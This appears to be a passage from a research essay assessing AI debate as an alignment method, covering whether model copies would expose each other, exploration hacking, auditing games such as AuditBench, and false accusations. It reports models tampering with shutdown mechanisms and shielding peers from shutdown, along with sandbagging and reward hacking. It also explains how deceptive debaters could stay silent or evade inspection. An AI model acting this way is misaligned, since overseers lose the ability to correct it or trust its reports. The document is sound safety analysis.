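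Recent experiments suggest that models sometimes protect each other. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) summarises tests of what models do when a peer faces shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with its own shutdown mechanism 2.3% of the time when alone and nearly 100% of the time when a peer was present. It wrote in its private reasoning that the peer would lose a collaborator if Gemini were shut down. GPT 5.2 misrepresented facts and tampered at moderate rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to help shut the peer down and argued that the peer deserved an appeals process.

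Resisting a shutdown is different from hiding a copy's misconduct, and debate would reward a model for exposing its copy, which might overcome any reluctance. A closer test would give a model a hidden goal and then reward it for exposing a copy of itself. An open refusal like Haiku's would be much less dangerous in debate than silence, because the developers would know the inspection hadn't happened.

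### Whether training can break the silence

Gradient descent can train Alice to expose Bob even if doing so harms her long-term goal. If she exposes him even once, perhaps by chance, the win makes exposure more likely next time. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued on these grounds that current training methods push reward-seeking agents to betray each other, and that collusion is more likely when training selects among whole models instead of individual actions. But the commenter assumed that the agents were not guarding their goals, so the argument applies only to a myopic Alice, not to one who would keep quiet to protect her goal.

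Relying on Alice to expose Bob by chance works only if she slips often enough. If she exposes him in one debate in 1,000, then 5,000 debates have a more than 99% chance of including at least one exposure. If her rate is one in a billion, even a million debates have only about a 0.1% chance. An Alice that understands this can keep the rate low by never looking for evidence against Bob.

Exploration hacking is when a model avoids a strategy that would earn high reward so that training cannot reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, treated it as the main barrier to successful debate training in their 2025 safety case sketch, an outline of the evidence that could show a system to be safe. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the results. Their argument requires training to reach a point where neither debater could gain much by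 changing its strategy. A debater that withholds its best counterarguments can make training look finished when it isn't. Buhl and colleagues called their focus on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch" and said nobody yet knew how to rule it out reliably.

They did suggest some tests. Developers could sample many answers from a model they trust and use the best to estimate how well a capable debater ought to do. If the trusted model sometimes finds damning evidence inside Bob and the stronger Alice never does, Alice is probably holding back. Developers could also freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward stays about the same, that is some evidence that she had not been avoiding better strategies. But if Bob is a copy of Alice, he might be holding back too, so a separately trained opponent would make the test more convincing. Tests like these only require developers to show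 that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, so nobody has to define scheming or recognise it inside a network.

Buhl and colleagues also avoided relying on the model to stay honest after training ends. In their plan, debates about the system's answers and actions continue after release, and developers regularly retrain it on the verdicts. The research agent works in an isolated data centre that the developers periodically reset, so a few bad actions should do little damage. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that this would not be enough where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Hubinger's scheme ends the debates before release, so if the copies have kept quiet until then, no later debate will give them a reason to speak.

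## Whether debaters can learn to find deception and prove it to a judge

Hubinger's second difficulty with inner alignment was that a debater willing to expose its opponent still has to know how. Debaters have to learn how to inspect another model, what bad behaviour to look for, and that inspecting the model can win the debate. They would learn this from examples, but an example of catching deception seems to require a deceptive model, which is "the very thing you're trying to avoid".

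Self-play normally produces the examples a system needs to learn from. A Go program that plays against itself sees good and bad moves in every game. But a debater sees deception only if some of its opponents are deceptive, and the better training works, the fewer deceptive opponents it will face.

### Why the incentive to look fades

A made-up example shows how quickly the incentive can disappear. Suppose Alice wins a share w of its debates by argument alone. Inspecting Bob lowers Alice's chance of winning by c, perhaps because it uses up a turn that Alice needed for a reply. A share q of opponents are deceptive, and Alice catches a share d of those it inspects. Assume for now that exposing a deceptive opponent always wins the debate and that Alice never makes a false accusation. Alice would have won some of those debates anyway, so inspection pays only if

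q × d × (1 − w) > c.

If Alice normally wins half her debates, catches 60% of deceptive opponents by inspecting them, and gives up two percentage points of her win rate to inspect, then inspection raises her win rate overall only if more than about 6.7% of opponents are deceptive. If only 1% are, inspection adds 0.3 points and takes away 2, so training will teach Alice to stop inspecting.

Because Bob is a copy of Alice, q depends on how often the model itself is deceptive. That rate may be zero for most of training and then jump to nearly 100% after some update, and it is unlikely to be a steady 1%. While it is zero, every inspection lowers the reward, so gradient descent makes inspection rarer. By the time deception appears, the model may have stopped inspecting, even if it would report a deceptive copy.

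If Alice is a beginner that catches only 3% of deceptive opponents, inspecting lowers its score even if every opponent is deceptive, because it gains 1.5 points and still gives up 2. With these numbers, Alice cannot learn to catch deception from scratch through the reward for winning.

Developers could reduce what a debater loses by inspecting if they gave each debater a separate turn for it. They could also deliberately include deceptive opponents. If one opponent in ten is deceptive, an Alice that catches 60% of them gains three points by inspecting, which is more than it loses. Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute that a good training signal probably requires producing deceptive models for the debaters to catch, or at least models that care about more than the current debate. Models of the second kind are probably safer to build, which is another reason to use per-episode myopia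 as the rule.

### Practising on planted flaws

Hubinger developed this idea in *Automating Auditing* (2021), a research proposal he wrote for Redwood Research. The proposal builds on a game that Chris Olah's team at OpenAI used to test transparency tools. In the game, one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to work out what changed. For example, the altered network might label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

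In Hubinger's version, an attacker alters a language model, and an auditor examines its internals without seeing the data used to alter it. A judge then scores the auditor's description of the problem. If the attacker has taught the model false facts about capital cities, an auditor who reports that the model is consistently wrong about capitals gets a high score. If the attacker has trained the model on one side's political media, an auditor who reports only that it talks about politics too much gets a lower score.

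Hubinger wanted people to play this game first and then train a language model to take over as auditor. Training would start with altered models paired with correct descriptions of what was wrong with them, from which the auditor would learn how to inspect a model and what to look for. He expected something like this to be a critical step for the transparency part of all eleven of his proposals.

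Human auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025), a team that included Hubinger, gave a model the goal of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal that goal. Three of four teams of auditors found the goal.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an auditing agent, an AI system that searches another model for hidden goals or behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about laws regulating AI. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run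 counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools never looked inside the network. The best of them had a helper model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, and this raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the network's internal activity helped with only one of the four ways of planting a behaviour:

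| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. With one set of models, the agent discovered the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it could use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can label. Some features related to government and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found the bias. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that used only prompts.

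A useful clue doesn't help an agent that cannot interpret it. In *AuditBench*, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the tests. Sparse autoencoders showed the agent features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Debaters might do better, since they would practise over many debates, while this agent had only instructions and tools.

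The success of prompting suggests that cross-examination, which Hubinger's procedure already includes, may expose more than inspection does, especially if debaters can also write part of the other copy's replies. But prompting works by getting a model to show its behaviour or talk about it, so it would be much less effective against a model that behaves well in every situation an examiner can create, which is the kind of model Hubinger wanted transparency tools for. None of the 14 planted behaviours is a goal that the model waits to act on until training ends.

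The scoring was also more lenient than a debate would be for Alice. The agent succeeded even if only one of its ten guesses was right, but a debater who made those guesses as accusations would have made nine false ones. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An inspector trained on planted flaws may learn to recognise signs of planting. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave concepts active in its network that are unrelated to the prompt. The inspector can look for these concepts, but that may not work on behaviour that developed during ordinary training.

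Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 replies, gave a function's output range as 2 to 9 when it was actually 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 replies, so the original names had probably caused the mistake.

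The researchers collected many such cases. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of three tools for reading the network's activity improved the predictions of Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For one tool, which describes a network's activity in ordinary language, the descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This is a serious gap for debate, because an accusation of deceptive alignment is a causal claim, namely that Bob behaves well because it believes the debate is training.

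Deception might still be easier to detect than a coding mistake, because a model that thinks about its deployment during a debate about a river has something out of place in its network, much like a planted flaw. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor only read the network's activity, since changing it would have come close to running the experiment. Hubinger's procedure, however, doesn't stop a debater from switching off a component and watching what happens.

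The way researchers plant a flaw also affects whether auditors find it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent then investigated 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but one, which pushes the network's activity towards honesty, made the age bias harder to find.

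Wang and colleagues had expected damage from the training to affect detection, and it did, but in no consistent direction. A tool that reads models' internal activity detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability. Success on planted flaws is therefore some evidence that inspection can work, but a debater that catches 60% of planted deceivers could catch a very different share of those that arise naturally.

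### Telling a true accusation from a false one

Real inspectors will also accuse harmless opponents. Suppose again that 1% of opponents are deceptive and that Alice catches 60% of them, but also accuses 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 debates, Alice will make about six true accusations and 50 false ones, so a judge who believes every accusation will be wrong about almost nine in ten of them.

Training would make this worse. If the judge believes every accusation, Alice can win every debate by inventing one, so Alice has no reason to inspect anything. Training would also teach the model to avoid whatever harmless computation the judge had mistaken for deception. A very sceptical judge also weakens the incentive to inspect. If the judge accepts only a third of Alice's true accusations, the effective detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, and inspection is worthwhile only if at least 20% of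 opponents are deceptive, up from 6.7%.

In Hubinger's auditing game, the judge knows what the attacker did and can check the auditor's answer against it. A debate judge has no known answer to check against and may know nothing about neural networks. In the town and river example, Alice switches off a component in Bob's network, and Bob then recommends giving an AI system control of the sluice gates. The component may have been hiding a real goal, or switching it off may have damaged the network and produced a strange answer.

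*AuditBench* contains a real example of this ambiguity. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, the model often confessed to misalignment it did not have. The auditing agent wasted time on these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% when it chatted with the model. A debater could win by showing a judge the same kind of false confession.

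*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with models that deliberately performed below their ability. Training such a model on a single correct demonstration consistently restored its full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

Comparisons would help a judge evaluate Alice's accusation. Alice could be required to switch off other components of Bob, or the corresponding component in a model known to be harmless. If those changes also produce requests for control of the sluice gates, the accusation fails. Developers could also measure how often an inspector accuses harmless models and tell the judge, although that rate might change once inspectors can win debates by making accusations.

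A judge could also ask for a prediction that anyone can test, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their edits. If Alice claims that Bob recommends the wall only when a question looks like an exercise, the judge can reword the question to look like a real request and put it to Bob 30 times, without knowing anything about networks. But this fails if Bob can always tell a test from deployment, because Bob will then behave well on every version the judge tries. Inspection is most valuable in this case, and the judge would have to rely on evidence from the network alone.

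Bob can answer the accusation, but this only helps the judge if it is harder to invent a convincing story about a network than to refute one. Such a story could easily become an obfuscated argument that neither side can check. Bob may also have no special insight into what the evidence about him means. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. The models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. If this result holds for larger models, it also weakens the case for using a copy of Bob as the inspector, since a different model of equal ability might understand Bob just as well.

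No published experiment appears to have let debaters inspect each other's networks. In recent debate experiments, such as those by Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, the debaters could use only words. An experiment closer to Hubinger's proposal would have debaters face both harmless opponents and opponents with planted goals, and measure how often judges accept true and false accusations.

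### Training models not to get caught

Even if judges could recognise good evidence, rewarding models for passing inspection might only make their deception harder to find. Suppose 10% of opponents are deceptive and inspectors catch 60% of them, so 6% of debates end in exposure. After more training, the figure falls to 0.6%. The verdicts would look the same whether only 1% of opponents were now deceptive and inspectors still caught 60% of them, or 10% were still deceptive and inspectors now caught only 6% of them.

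Testing the inspectors on planted models might not reveal the difference. Those models weren't trained against these inspectors, so the inspectors might still catch 60% of them while missing nearly all the deception that survived in the debaters.

Hubinger raised this danger in his podcast interview, and he also warned in his overview that training on an overseer's verdict could produce models that pass inspection without meeting the condition the overseer meant to enforce. This can happen even if no model sets out to hide anything, because training favours any network that passes, including those the tools misread. In *Automating Auditing*, he concluded that any transparency measure must be highly robust before developers train on it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, lists models that learn to evade interpretability and auditing methods among the main challenges.

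Hubinger proposed starting early, before a model has anything to hide, and keeping the overseer strong. A copy of the model keeps pace with it in general ability, but the copy gets better at inspection only if it keeps practising, and practice is rewarded least when deception is rare.

Hubinger noted that Olah preferred to use transparency tools as an independent check rather than in training. Developers could combine the two approaches by giving debaters some tools and reserving others for a final audit. If the audit revealed deception that the debaters had missed, developers would know that training had failed. They would have to change the training method, because retraining the model until it passed the audit would turn the reserved tools into another training target.
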